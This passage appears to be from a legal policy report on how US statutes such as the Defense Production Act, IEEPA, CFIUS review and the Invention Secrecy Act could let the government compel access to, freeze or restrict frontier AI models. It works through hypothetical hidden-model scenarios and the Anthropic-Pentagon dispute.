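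The closest precedent is the Justice Department's effort in 2015 and 2016 to have courts make Apple help it get into suspects' locked iPhones. In a New York drug case, a magistrate judge refused, concluding that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". In California, another magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the security of a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone. No appeals court ruled on either request.

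In the Apple cases, the government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. Rozenshtein points out that the Defense Production Act would be a stronger basis, because Congress wrote it to compel companies to act. The Apple cases still help Anthropic because they show that a judge was reluctant to find that Congress had implicitly authorized the government to force a company to provide technical help. A retraining order would also require much more work than Apple faced, and would produce a new version of Anthropic's main product.

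Retraining Claude would depend on a small number of specialists, and section 101(a) expressly excludes "contracts of employment". The president could order Anthropic to do the retraining but could not use this section to stop its researchers from resigning. Section 707 shields companies that obey an order, but Baker doubts that it covers tort claims, such as a suit by someone injured by a faulty product. A company forced to supply a model it considers unsafe would want protection from such claims.

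Anthropic could also argue under the First Amendment that choosing how to train a model is an editorial decision, like choosing what to publish, and that an order to remove safeguards would force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The argument would be stronger if the government tried to change the version of Claude that the public uses. The output of a separate model for classified military work would go mostly to soldiers and analysts who knew that the government had ordered the model, so a court might see the order as procurement of a tool. The speech claim would be weaker still if the Pentagon wanted only to remove the contract limits, because Anthropic would not have to change the model.

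### How an unused threat can work

Bullock expected that if Hegseth issued an order, Anthropic would comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. The judge might have ruled within days. By only threatening an order, Hegseth avoided that ruling but still left Anthropic's executives to weigh the risk of prosecution, the loss of government business and the alarm of investors and customers. Rozenshtein writes that Hegseth "doesn't need to win in court". He only had to make an order seem likely enough that Anthropic would change its behavior.

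Baker had described the same effect in 2021 in a less hostile setting. The Biden administration got most of what it wanted from vaccine manufacturers through consultation and ordinary priority ratings, while everyone knew that the president also had the allocation power. An untested power can be more useful for bargaining than one that courts have defined, because companies do not know its limits. If the government had lost in court, every other AI developer would have learned how much it could refuse.

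The threat had failed against Anthropic within two days. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work, so the DPA threat does not explain their decisions. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement preserved human responsibility for the use of force and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the Pentagon may have objected less to such limits than to a supplier's independent control over them. The deal would have weakened the case for a DPA order by giving the military another supplier.

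Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential. A government can, however, need a product and distrust the company that makes it, and the six-month handover suggests that the Pentagon was in roughly that position. But once the administration had carried out the first threat and Trump had told every agency to stop using Claude, government lawyers would have had great difficulty arguing to a judge that national defense required Anthropic to supply it.

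The DPA threat also put political support for the Act at risk. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee that handles the Act, warned that Hegseth would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). That consensus matters because the Act needs regular renewal. The Congressional Research Service describes limits on Title I in the House renewal bill. Under those limits, Trump would have had to connect his demand for Claude to a national emergency, which he could have declared himself.

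The bill (US House of Representatives, 2026) would also limit control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. In June, an amendment to the annual defense bill, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), included the same language. If the Act lapses on December 11, the president immediately loses the power to issue new Title I orders but can still collect information under section 705 for two more years.

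### Title I and the three hidden models

Officials have to describe a product to order it. In version A, where the company's leaders are hiding the model, a rated order for access to the company's best product would get officials only the older model that it already sells. Officials could instead order "your most capable model, whether or not released". The company would then have to supply the hidden model, lie or refuse. Commerce's regulations require a supplier that refuses to give its reasons in writing, and an honest reason, such as that the company keeps the model for its own use, would reveal that the model exists. Title I could expose a hidden model by accident, but a section 705 survey would be a much better way to look for one.

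If officials then learned about the model, the company could still cite the exception for things it makes only for its own use, because its staff use the model to write code and it has never filled an outside order for it. That exception would apply only until Commerce directed otherwise. The dispute would then be about the statute, and the government would be in a better position than if it were demanding a retrained Claude, because the company has already built the model. The company also sells an older model to federal agencies, so the government could describe the new one as an improved version of the same service.

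The government's case would be strongest if it asked only to use the model through the company's own servers. Demanding a copy of the weights would go further, because the company sells access to the model but does not supply the weights to anyone. The two sides would also probably dispute the price. Baker notes that nothing in the Act makes companies accept less than fair market value, but a model that nobody has ever sold has no market price. Officials would also need the company's internal test results, or tests of their own, to be sure they were getting the full model and not a deliberately weakened one.

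The allocation power might give the government more than access, since it covers facilities as well as services. The president could try to reserve time in the Oregon data center and have the model search power-grid software for flaws before it did any work for the company. Courts have barely examined the wording he would rely on, but the order would at least resemble the Korean War practice of dividing scarce capacity between military and civilian needs.

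In version B, the company cannot supply the model because it has no copy and thinks the training run failed. The two engineers can supply it, and the Act applies to individuals. Officials could in theory order the engineers to accept a contract, but could not force them into government jobs, because the Act excludes employment contracts. Officials who had identified the engineers would be more likely to send the police. Officials could also tell the company, which would have strong reason to recover its property and might then sell the government access voluntarily.

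The firm in version C would have more trouble claiming that it keeps the model for its own use, because it tests network defenses for the foreign fund's other companies. Under the regulation, a supplier that has provided similar services in the past two years must accept rated orders up to the amount it provided in that period. The Pentagon could order the same kind of testing and have its work done before the fund's. But a priority rating would not stop the firm from sending the fund a copy of the weights, which takes little time. To prevent that under Title I, the president would have to allocate the model on the condition that no copy leave the country. That would use a power to distribute supplies to ban an export, and government lawyers would have a stronger case under the laws written for foreign transactions.

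## Emergency economic powers over foreign dealings

If the firm in version C were about to send the foreign fund its copy of the weights, a president could try to stop it under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most American sanctions. IEEPA lets a president freeze property and forbid transactions within hours, but only if a foreigner has an interest in the property. That condition puts the all-American company in version A almost entirely out of the statute's reach.

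### The foreign threat

Congress imposed the condition deliberately. IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which gave presidents broad control over trade in wartime and, later, in any national emergency. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), an appeal in an Iran sanctions case, Judge Scirica recounts how presidents tended to let those emergencies continue after the crisis had passed. In 1977, Congress confined the old law to wartime and wrote IEEPA for peacetime emergencies. IEEPA kept most of the old powers but, according to the House committee's report on the bill, left out the powers to take title to foreign property, to seize records and to regulate purely domestic transactions.

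Before using IEEPA, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must originate "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". Each new threat needs its own declaration, according to the text of the Act published by OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions.

Judges have historically declined to review whether an emergency is real, as Scirica notes, so a president could probably satisfy this requirement even for an American model by saying that foreign spies might steal it. He might not need a new declaration, because President Obama declared an emergency over foreign hacking in April 2015 and President Trump renewed it for another year in March 2026, in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled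 Activities* (2026). Officials could use that emergency against foreigners trying to obtain a hidden model, without a new proclamation that might warn the insider. They could not easily use it against the American company itself, because it concerns hacking that people abroad carry out or direct.

### Freezing property and demanding records

*Presidential authorities*, the section of the U.S. Code that grants the powers, lets a president investigate almost any dealing with property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", block it during the investigation, or regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit it. These dealings include holding, using, transferring or exporting the property. A separate clause covers foreign exchange, bank transfers that involve a foreign interest, and imports and exports of currency or securities.

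The government mostly uses these powers to block, or freeze, property. The owner keeps title but cannot use, sell or move the property without a Treasury license. If officials froze a model, its weights would stay on the server, but nobody could lawfully run them. Since 2001, officials have also been able to freeze property on suspicion of foreign involvement, while they are still investigating.

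The president may also require "any person" to keep full records, to give "complete information" under oath before, during or after a transaction, and to produce contracts, letters and other papers. This power resembles section 705, but the questions must concern foreign dealings or be otherwise needed to enforce the Act. An official could ask a developer which foreigners have access to its models, but could not ask for a list of every model it has trained.

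IEEPA's penalties are much heavier than those under section 705. A willful violation carries up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine. Even without proof of willfulness, the government can impose a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A person who complies in good faith is immune from lawsuits for doing so. If a company challenges an order that rests on classified information, the government may show it to the judge without showing it to the company.

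Only one clause lets the president take ownership of property. Congress added it in October 2001, and it applies only during armed hostilities involving the United States, or after a foreign government or foreign individuals have attacked the country. The president must also determine that the foreign owner planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used the clause on March 20, 2003, as the Iraq war began, to confiscate Iraqi government funds that the United States had already frozen. Because the clause covers only foreigners' property, a president could not use it to take an American company's weights even in wartime.

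### The exception for informational materials

Congress barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "any information or informational materials". It added this exception in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. Treasury interpreted the exception to exclude intangible transmissions such as television signals, so in 1994 Congress extended it to information "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and added compact disks and CD-ROMs to the list of examples. Courts have not settled whether model weights, or the text a model produces, count as informational materials.

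The closest precedent on software is the case of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who sold a program called ChemPlan to Iran's state petrochemical company. ChemPlan combined a database of chemical processes with a tool for estimating production costs. A jury convicted Amirnazmi of violating IEEPA, among other crimes, and he received a four-year sentence. On appeal, he argued that ChemPlan was informational material.

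Under Treasury's regulations, some software qualifies, but not material "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions". Scirica upheld that rule and distinguished mass-produced material, which the exception protects, from material made for a particular buyer. ChemPlan was not protected because Amirnazmi tailored it to customers, who could enter their own data and get customized reports. The court deferred to Treasury under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The decision still binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but judges elsewhere can reject Treasury's reading.

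The exception blocked President Trump's attempt to restrict TikTok in 2020. That August, he issued orders against two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat. The Commerce Department then prohibited American companies from distributing TikTok in app stores, hosting it or carrying its traffic. The government argued that it was regulating only business dealings, not what TikTok's users posted.

Two judges rejected that argument, for different reasons. In *Marland v. Trump*, decided in October 2020, Judge Wendy Beetlestone looked at the effect of the prohibitions. According to ASIL Insights (2021), she found that users would no longer be able to exchange informational materials on the app, and that the government was ignoring the word "indirectly". In December, in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia looked instead at the government's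 purpose. In its own memorandum, Commerce said it aimed to keep users' data from China and Chinese propaganda out of the United States. It defined the data as including text, images, video and audio, so Nichols concluded that the government was targeting information. As an example, he said the government might be able to close the New York Times for smuggling drugs alongside its papers, but could not cut off its ink suppliers to stop the news.

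In September 2020, a magistrate judge in San Francisco blocked the WeChat ban because the app's users had raised serious questions under the First Amendment. All three rulings were preliminary, and President Biden withdrew the bans in 2021 before any appeals court had decided the issue. In 2024, Congress passed a new statute to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app.

For model weights, the text of the exception favors the developer, because it covers "any information" regardless of format and weights are a file. The government would answer that the listed examples, such as films, posters and news feeds, are things people read, watch or listen to. It would say that weights are more like a machine than a book, because people run them to get work done. That argument is reasonable, but Treasury has weakened it by letting some software qualify for the exception.

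Under Treasury's rule, a finished set of weights would have a fair claim to protection because it exists before the sale and is identical for every buyer. The answers a model gives a foreign customer would have a weaker claim, because they do not exist until the customer asks for them and are customized much as ChemPlan's reports were. The government could therefore find it easier to stop a developer from giving a foreign customer the model's answers than from sending the customer the whole model, even though the latter is far more dangerous.

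Congress also excluded some exports from the exception, including those "otherwise controlled" under two sections of an older export law. It repealed both sections and replaced the law in 2018, but IEEPA still refers to them, so lawyers could dispute whether controls under the new law count. Controls on weights are also uncertain. The first ones came in the January 2025 export rule known as the diffusion rule and applied to models above a computing threshold, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In February 2026, it sent a replacement meant to rescind parts of the diffusion rule for White House review, then withdrew it two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

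### Cloud customers and foreign technology

So far, the government has used IEEPA in AI policy mainly to try to find out which foreigners rent American computers. Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021. According to the law firm Steptoe, he told Commerce to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and keep records on them. He also told it to impose restrictions, called "special measures", on countries and people who use American clouds for hacking. Biden's 2023 AI order added a duty to report foreign customers who train large models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

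In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule to carry out both orders. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule would also have covered foreign companies that resell American cloud services, and it resembled know-your-customer checks in other industries. To find its foreign customers, a provider would have had to ask all its customers, including Americans, who they were.

When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the basis for the proposal's reports on large training runs. His own 2021 order, the basis for its identity checks, remains, and his March 2026 renewal of the hacking emergency lists it among the steps taken under that emergency. But AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as proposed, not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Until Commerce issues a final rule, cloud providers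 have no duty under the 2021 order to check anyone's identity.

BIS has since approached the same problem through export controls on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. The rule took effect on November 19 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. To comply, a data center's operator must know who its largest customers are, but the rule gives it no reason to look closely at a small American consulting firm like the one in version B.

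Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in May 2019, covers technology coming into the country. He declared an emergency over the threat from foreign-controlled technology companies and authorized the Commerce Department to prohibit dealings in information and communications technology from suppliers that a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs. Commerce used the order in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Officials could use it against a Chinese model on sale in the United States, but to use it against a hidden American model, they would have to show that a foreign adversary had gained control of its supplier.

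### What the tariff ruling changed

The government's worst loss under IEEPA came in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Trump's tariffs. He had imposed duties of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner and at one point raised the total on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. The six justices in the majority split over the major questions doctrine, but all of them joined the part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that analyzed IEEPA's wording.

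Roberts reasoned that IEEPA lists the president's powers in nine verbs and mentions neither tariffs nor duties. The government relied on "regulate", but it could not identify any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxation would have made part of the law unconstitutional. No president had previously used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the law's nearly fifty-year history.

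The ruling does little to protect a firm that wants to send a powerful model abroad. Roberts described the Act's verbs as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples. Forbidding a company to sell its weights to a foreign government would be a familiar use of the Act. Charging the company a percentage of the price for permission to sell would probably fail, because that looks like a tax.

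An order to hand the weights to the government would fall between those cases. The government could point out that the Act lets the president "direct and compel" a "transfer" of property. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made banks transfer frozen Iranian assets as part of the deal that ended the hostage crisis. But those assets belonged to Iran. If "compel" let the president take any property he chose for the government, Congress would have had no reason to write a separate confiscation clause limited to armed hostilities. Roberts reasoned similarly that if "regulate" were as broad as the dissenters thought, the other eight verbs would be "wasted ink". A court that followed that reasoning would probably let the president freeze a model in which a foreign party has an interest, but not take it.

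### How thin the foreign link can be

The words "any interest" give the government its best means of applying the Act to an American company. Treasury's sanctions regulations define an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". In 2002, a federal appeals court in Chicago let the government freeze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity. The charity argued that an American corporation owned the money, but the court held that the Act applied based on who stood to benefit, and that the charity held its funds for people abroad.

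Taken literally, the phrase could cover nearly every large company. A pensioner in Toronto who owns an index fund has an indirect interest in hundreds of American corporations. A president might claim that this let him control all their models, but this would be the kind of sweeping new reading that failed in the tariff case. He would struggle even without the major questions doctrine, because a shareholder does not own the company's files and Congress deliberately left purely domestic transactions out of the Act. Unlike the Illinois charity, which existed to send money abroad, a developer with a few foreign shareholders does not exist to serve them.

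The Constitution limits these powers too. In 2011, the federal appeals court for the western states held that Treasury should have obtained a warrant before freezing the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon. The government would probably face the same objection if it froze a developer's servers in those states, although judges make exceptions in urgent cases.

### IEEPA and the three hidden models

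In version A, the weights are in Oregon and Ohio and belong to an American company with only American shareholders. A president could declare an emergency over the risk of foreign theft, but there would still be no foreign interest in the model to regulate. The chips may have come from Taiwan, but the manufacturer keeps no interest in them once the company has paid. A foreign researcher on the team also doesn't own any part of the weights just by working on them.

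That could change if the company sold a foreign bank access to the hidden model. The bank would then have an interest in the contract, and the president could cancel the deal. If the company moved its backup to a server in Canada, he could forbid the export, though the copy would probably arrive before officials learned of it. Neither the sale nor the move would clearly let him freeze the original in Oregon. He could, however, block foreign sales of the company's older model, and the threat of losing those sales might persuade the chief executive to disclose the hidden one.

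Version B also begins as a domestic case, because the engineers, the cloud provider and the consulting firm are all American. Even a finalized customer-identification rule would mainly have flagged foreign customers. The Act would apply if the engineers took on a foreign partner who shared their trading profits, because the partner would have an interest in the money and perhaps in the business. Treasury could then freeze the firm's accounts. Freezing the weights would be harder, because they still belong to the engineers' employer.

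If the engineers dealt with someone in a country under heavy sanctions, the government would not need a new order. In 2019 the Justice Department charged Virgil Griffith, an American citizen, under IEEPA for giving a talk and technical advice in North Korea on using cryptocurrency to evade sanctions. He had supplied only his own knowledge, but he pleaded guilty and was sentenced to more than five years in prison. Engineers who sold a North Korean buyer the software flaws they had collected would be in at least as much legal trouble.

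The Act fits version C best. The fund owns 20 percent of the firm, so the president could freeze the fund's shares, stop payments to it and forbid the firm to deal with it. A freeze on the fund would not automatically extend to the firm, because Treasury usually extends a freeze only when blocked owners hold at least 50 percent. The president could name the firm separately if he found that it was acting for the fund. Treasury could also question the American directors under oath about what the fund had asked for, and it could freeze the weights during an investigation if it argued that the fund already had an interest in them.

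The informational-materials exception would be the firm's best defense. The weights are finished and the fund wants an ordinary copy, so the firm could win even under Scirica's reading, which binds the federal courts in Delaware, where the firm is registered. If officials wrote that they aimed to keep the file from leaving the country, they would give the firm the same kind of evidence that Commerce's memorandum gave TikTok. They would do better to target the fund's money and its dealings with the firm as a whole. For the copy itself, they would probably prefer export-control law, which the government used against two Anthropic models in June 2026. They could use foreign-investment review for the fund's shares and board seat.

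## Review of foreign investment in AI companies

The foreign fund in version C owns a fifth of the firm and fills one of its five board seats. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can examine a stake like that, attach conditions to it or recommend that the president undo it. The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee, which consists of officials from nine departments and White House offices. It reviews only foreign investments, so it has no authority over a developer that has never taken foreign money.

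President Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) in 1975 to monitor foreign investment. In 1988, Congress added section 721 to the Defense Production Act (DPA) to let the president block foreign takeovers. A 2018 reform extended review to some minority stakes. Section 721 is permanent, unlike most of the DPA.

### Which investments count

Section 721 covers any deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it, so no fixed ownership percentage is required. A minority shareholder who can veto the company's main decisions may have control.

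Since the 2018 reform, the committee can also review smaller investments in a business that develops critical technologies, runs critical infrastructure or holds sensitive personal data about Americans. The investment must give the foreign investor a board seat or board observer, access to nonpublic technical information, or a say in certain important decisions. The committee normally has no jurisdiction if the investor gets only shares and their votes, but it can review a later change in the investor's rights or a deal structured to avoid review.

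It is unclear whether a frontier model is a critical technology. Congress defined the term by pointing to existing control lists, which cover weapons, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens and some commercial technology. A model on none of these lists is not a critical technology, however dangerous it is. The diffusion rule, which is not being enforced, added the weights of some very large models to the Commerce Department's list, but lawyers could dispute whether that entry still counts.

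The committee can more easily argue that it has jurisdiction over a developer with a popular chatbot than over a small firm with no public product, because only the chatbot developer has records of conversations with the public. Millions of people tell chatbots about their health and finances, so those records probably include sensitive personal data.

### Filing and review

Most filings are voluntary. Companies file because the government will not normally reopen a deal that the committee has cleared, a protection known as safe harbor.

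Filing is mandatory in two main cases. The first is when an investor with substantial foreign-government ownership buys a large stake in a business from one of the three sensitive groups. Compute Law Blog gives the threshold as 25 percent of the votes. The second covers many deals in which the business would need a license to export its critical technology to the investor. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

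The committee has 45 days to review a full notice and another 45 to investigate if needed. It can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, and the president then has 15 days to decide. These periods total at most 120 days, but the clock stops when Congress fails to fund the government. According to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, such lapses stopped the clock on active cases for more than 120 days in total. Companies can also restart the clock by withdrawing a notice with the committee's permission and filing again.

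A filing is a form of disclosure order because the committee can require the companies to supply whatever information it needs to judge the risk. A chief executive or a designee must certify in writing that the answers are accurate and complete. Officials may not publish the filing or confirm that it exists, though they may share it with Congress and allied governments.

The committee's regulations also let it issue subpoenas, but that power comes from section 705 of the DPA, which is not permanent. If the DPA lapsed, the committee could still review a deal, but a company might try to contest its subpoenas, though few would want to while asking the same officials for approval.

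The committee also looks for deals that the parties have not reported to it, using tips, news reports, commercial databases and classified intelligence. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) warns clients that the teams doing this work have more tools than ever, and expects AI infrastructure to draw disproportionate attention.

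### Conditions, monitors and the golden share

If the committee finds a risk, it usually negotiates a set of conditions, known as a mitigation agreement. It adopted conditions for about 12 percent of the notices filed in 2025, and at the end of that year it was monitoring 234 sets of conditions. Officials made 40 site visits, where they interviewed staff, inspected records and tested access controls.

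CFIUS could apply several of its listed conditions to an AI developer. A company may have to keep technical information from the investor, keep certain facilities in the United States, and admit government inspectors and outside auditors. It may also have to appoint a government-approved security officer, director or board observer. Some agreements guarantee supplies to the government for a set period, so officials could use such an agreement to get access to a model without the legal fight that a Title I order would cause.

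The Trump administration went further in the steel industry. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and approved the purchase that June, after the companies gave the government a "golden share". According to Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025*, the share has no economic value but lets the government veto certain corporate and operational changes. The law firm O'Melveny calls this a major shift, partly because some of the commitments had nothing to do with national security. It adds that companies have few alternatives to the committee's terms, because courts do not review decisions on the merits.

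An AI developer that needed foreign capital could face a similar demand. It could argue that the demand exceeds section 721, which requires conditions to address a risk that arises "as a result of the covered transaction". The statute expressly shields only the president's decisions from judicial review, so the developer could challenge the committee's conditions in the federal appeals court in Washington. But the president might then block the deal, and most companies would rather accept the conditions than lose the investment.

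### Undoing a completed deal

The president can prohibit a deal before or after it closes and ask a court to order the investor to sell. He must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might act in a way that threatens national security, and judge that other laws, apart from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), are inadequate to protect it.

The threat of an order is often enough to make a foreign owner sell. Beijing Kunlun Tech, a Chinese games company, bought about 60 percent of the dating app Grindr in 2016 and the rest in 2018, for roughly $245 million in total, without notifying the committee. Grindr held its users' locations, private messages and, in some cases, HIV status. Reuters later reported that Kunlun had given engineers in Beijing access to some of this information. After the committee intervened, Kunlun agreed in May 2019 to sell the app within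 about a year, and in March 2020 it found a buyer willing to pay about $608 million.

Kunlun more than doubled its money, so the forced sale was hardly a punishment. The sale also could not erase anything the engineers had already copied. Similarly, a president can force a fund to sell its shares in an AI company, but the sale would not retrieve model weights already on the fund's servers.

In July 2025, Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, a Californian maker of video displays that Suirui had bought five years earlier. Suirui did not cooperate, and in February 2026 the Justice Department sued to enforce the order in what it called the first such case in a federal district court, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

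Ralls Corporation, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, won the main court ruling on the procedural protections the government must give an investor. In 2012, Ralls bought four small companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy training area, and notified the committee only afterwards. The committee ordered it to stop construction. President Obama then ordered it to sell the companies and remove what it had built. The government did not tell Ralls what evidence it had relied on.

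In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that President Obama had taken Ralls's property without due process of law. The government had to tell Ralls what it planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to respond before issuing a final order. Ralls kept these rights even though it had closed the deal without seeking approval.

The court in *Ralls* did not require officials to reveal classified evidence, and it accepted that judges could not review Obama's conclusion that the purchase threatened national security. It sent Ralls's challenge to the committee's interim orders back to the lower court, and the two sides settled in 2015. An AI company could therefore use *Ralls* to get an explanation and some time, but probably not to save a deal that a president was determined to stop. The explanation may contain little if the best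 evidence about a model is classified.

### Gulf money in the leading developers

MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, is the most prominent foreign-government investor in American frontier AI. The AI company G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched the firm in 2024. MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

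Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in OpenAI in 2025 in a funding round that valued the company at $300 billion, The National (2026) reported. It also joined xAI's $20 billion round, co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic and joined Anthropic's next round, which raised $65 billion. The round sizes are totals from all investors, not MGX's share. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund had joined an earlier $13 billion Anthropic round, according to EnterpriseAM. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for seldom acknowledging Abu Dhabi's stake while warning about authoritarian governments.

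None of the companies appears to have said publicly whether the committee reviewed these stakes or imposed conditions. If MGX received no board seat, technical information or influence over decisions, the committee may have had no jurisdiction. Trump's February 2025 investment policy encourages this kind of passive foreign investment.

The public record on AI chip companies is better. In 2023, the Biden administration made a fund backed by the Saudi oil company Aramco sell its stake in Rain, a chip start-up (Ronik, 2023, *U.S. Intervenes in Saudi-Backed AI Startup Deal Over Security*). In March 2025, the committee cleared G42's investment in the chipmaker Cerebras after the companies changed the deal to give G42 only nonvoting shares. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* objects that G42 had close ties to Chinese companies, and lists the approval among ten decisions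 that helped the Emirates after Emirati investors bought 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The timing suggests that the cryptocurrency investment may have influenced the committee, but does not prove it.

Treasury has begun a pilot program to speed up reviews for investors it already knows. Dechert cautions that joining does not guarantee approval, and expects Chinese investors to face heavier scrutiny. Some American AI companies were excluding Chinese investors from their stock-market listings by June, according to The Business Times' *China investors being shut out* (2026).

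### An old stake and a new model

Suppose a Gulf fund owns 2 percent of a large AI developer, which later trains a powerful model in secret. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) may be able to use the fund's stake as grounds to examine the model, depending mainly on what happened when the fund invested.

If a foreign investor's stake in an AI company was passive, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) had no jurisdiction over it, and does not gain jurisdiction if the company later builds a dangerous model. If the stake came with a board seat and the parties never filed, CFIUS can open a review years later, as it did with Jupiter Systems. It could then ask about the new model, because the risk includes what the investor might learn or take.

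Officials have much less power over a deal the committee has already cleared. They can reopen it if a party gave the committee false information or left out something material. They could use that ground against a company that concealed a finished model from its filing, but not against one that trained the model a year after clearance. In the second case, safe harbor would protect the deal unless the company had accepted conditions and seriously breached them.

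The committee therefore keeps its authority over the deal only if it never cleared it or if a mitigation agreement is still in force. These agreements can last indefinitely and bind the company's successors. Even then, officials would struggle to justify demanding every new model from a developer because of one small shareholder. They could more easily justify inspecting the controls that keep the fund from accessing the weights, and that inspection might reveal the model.

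Frontier developers also need so much capital that they keep raising more. MGX, for example, invested in Anthropic twice within a few months. Each new investment can give the committee another opportunity for review if it gives the investor the necessary rights. Expanding the rights attached to existing shares can also create that opportunity.

### The foreign fund in version C

The all-American company in version A has made no deal for the committee to review. Massey (2025) observes in *AI Foundation Models and National Security* that investment rules do not cover open-source software because people can use it without a transaction. For the same reason, the rules do not cover a company that trains a model with American money and keeps it secret. If the company later sought investment from the Gulf, it could probably avoid a filing by selling only passive shares.

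The two engineers in version B have no investors either. Auditors might still have caught them if their employer had been under a mitigation agreement that required checks on who was copying weights. An agreement that only kept foreigners out of the company's systems would not have helped, because both engineers were Americans with valid passwords.

The committee can review the fund's investment in version C, but its authority is less clear than the fund's board seat suggests. The fund's 20 percent stake is below the 25 percent threshold for mandatory filing, so the firm may not have had to file. One director out of five does not give the fund control unless it also has vetoes or some other influence. If the fund has no control, the committee must show that the firm belongs to one of the three sensitive groups.

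The model is the most likely basis for reviewing the investment. The Commerce Department's export control list already includes some software specially designed to deliver hacking tools, and officials could argue that a model able to break into networks belongs on it. The firm would reply that its model is general-purpose and is also used to design drugs. If the model is on the list, the firm might also have broken the law by not filing, because exporting the model to the fund's country may require a license.

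If the committee had jurisdiction, it could immediately forbid the firm to give the fund a copy while the review continued. Section 721 lets the committee impose interim conditions on a completed deal without a declared emergency. It has no exception for informational materials like the one in IEEPA that helped TikTok in 2020, but the firm might still raise a First Amendment claim.

The review would also force the firm to disclose the model. A final agreement could replace the fund's director with a government-approved American, put a security officer in the Texas data center and give officials the right to inspect it.

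The committee can act only if it learns about the investment. A private share sale that a dozen people know about might not appear in any commercial database, and the fund has no reason to announce it. The firm could end a review by persuading the fund to sell its shares. The committee could attach conditions to the sale, but the firm would keep the model and could continue using it, backed by American investors.

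## Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order an American to keep his invention secret, but only once he applies for a patent. They can do so even if he paid for the invention himself and has no dealings abroad, whereas foreign-investment review requires a foreign investor.

Congress let officials keep patent applications secret during both world wars. By 1951, a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the wartime power and release the inventions still under secrecy orders. Congress therefore made the power permanent, according to Nestor's 2026 law review article *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*.

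### From application to order

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for making the invention public. The application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person in the field to make and use it. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) normally publishes applications after eighteen months, and anyone, including foreign engineers, can then read them.

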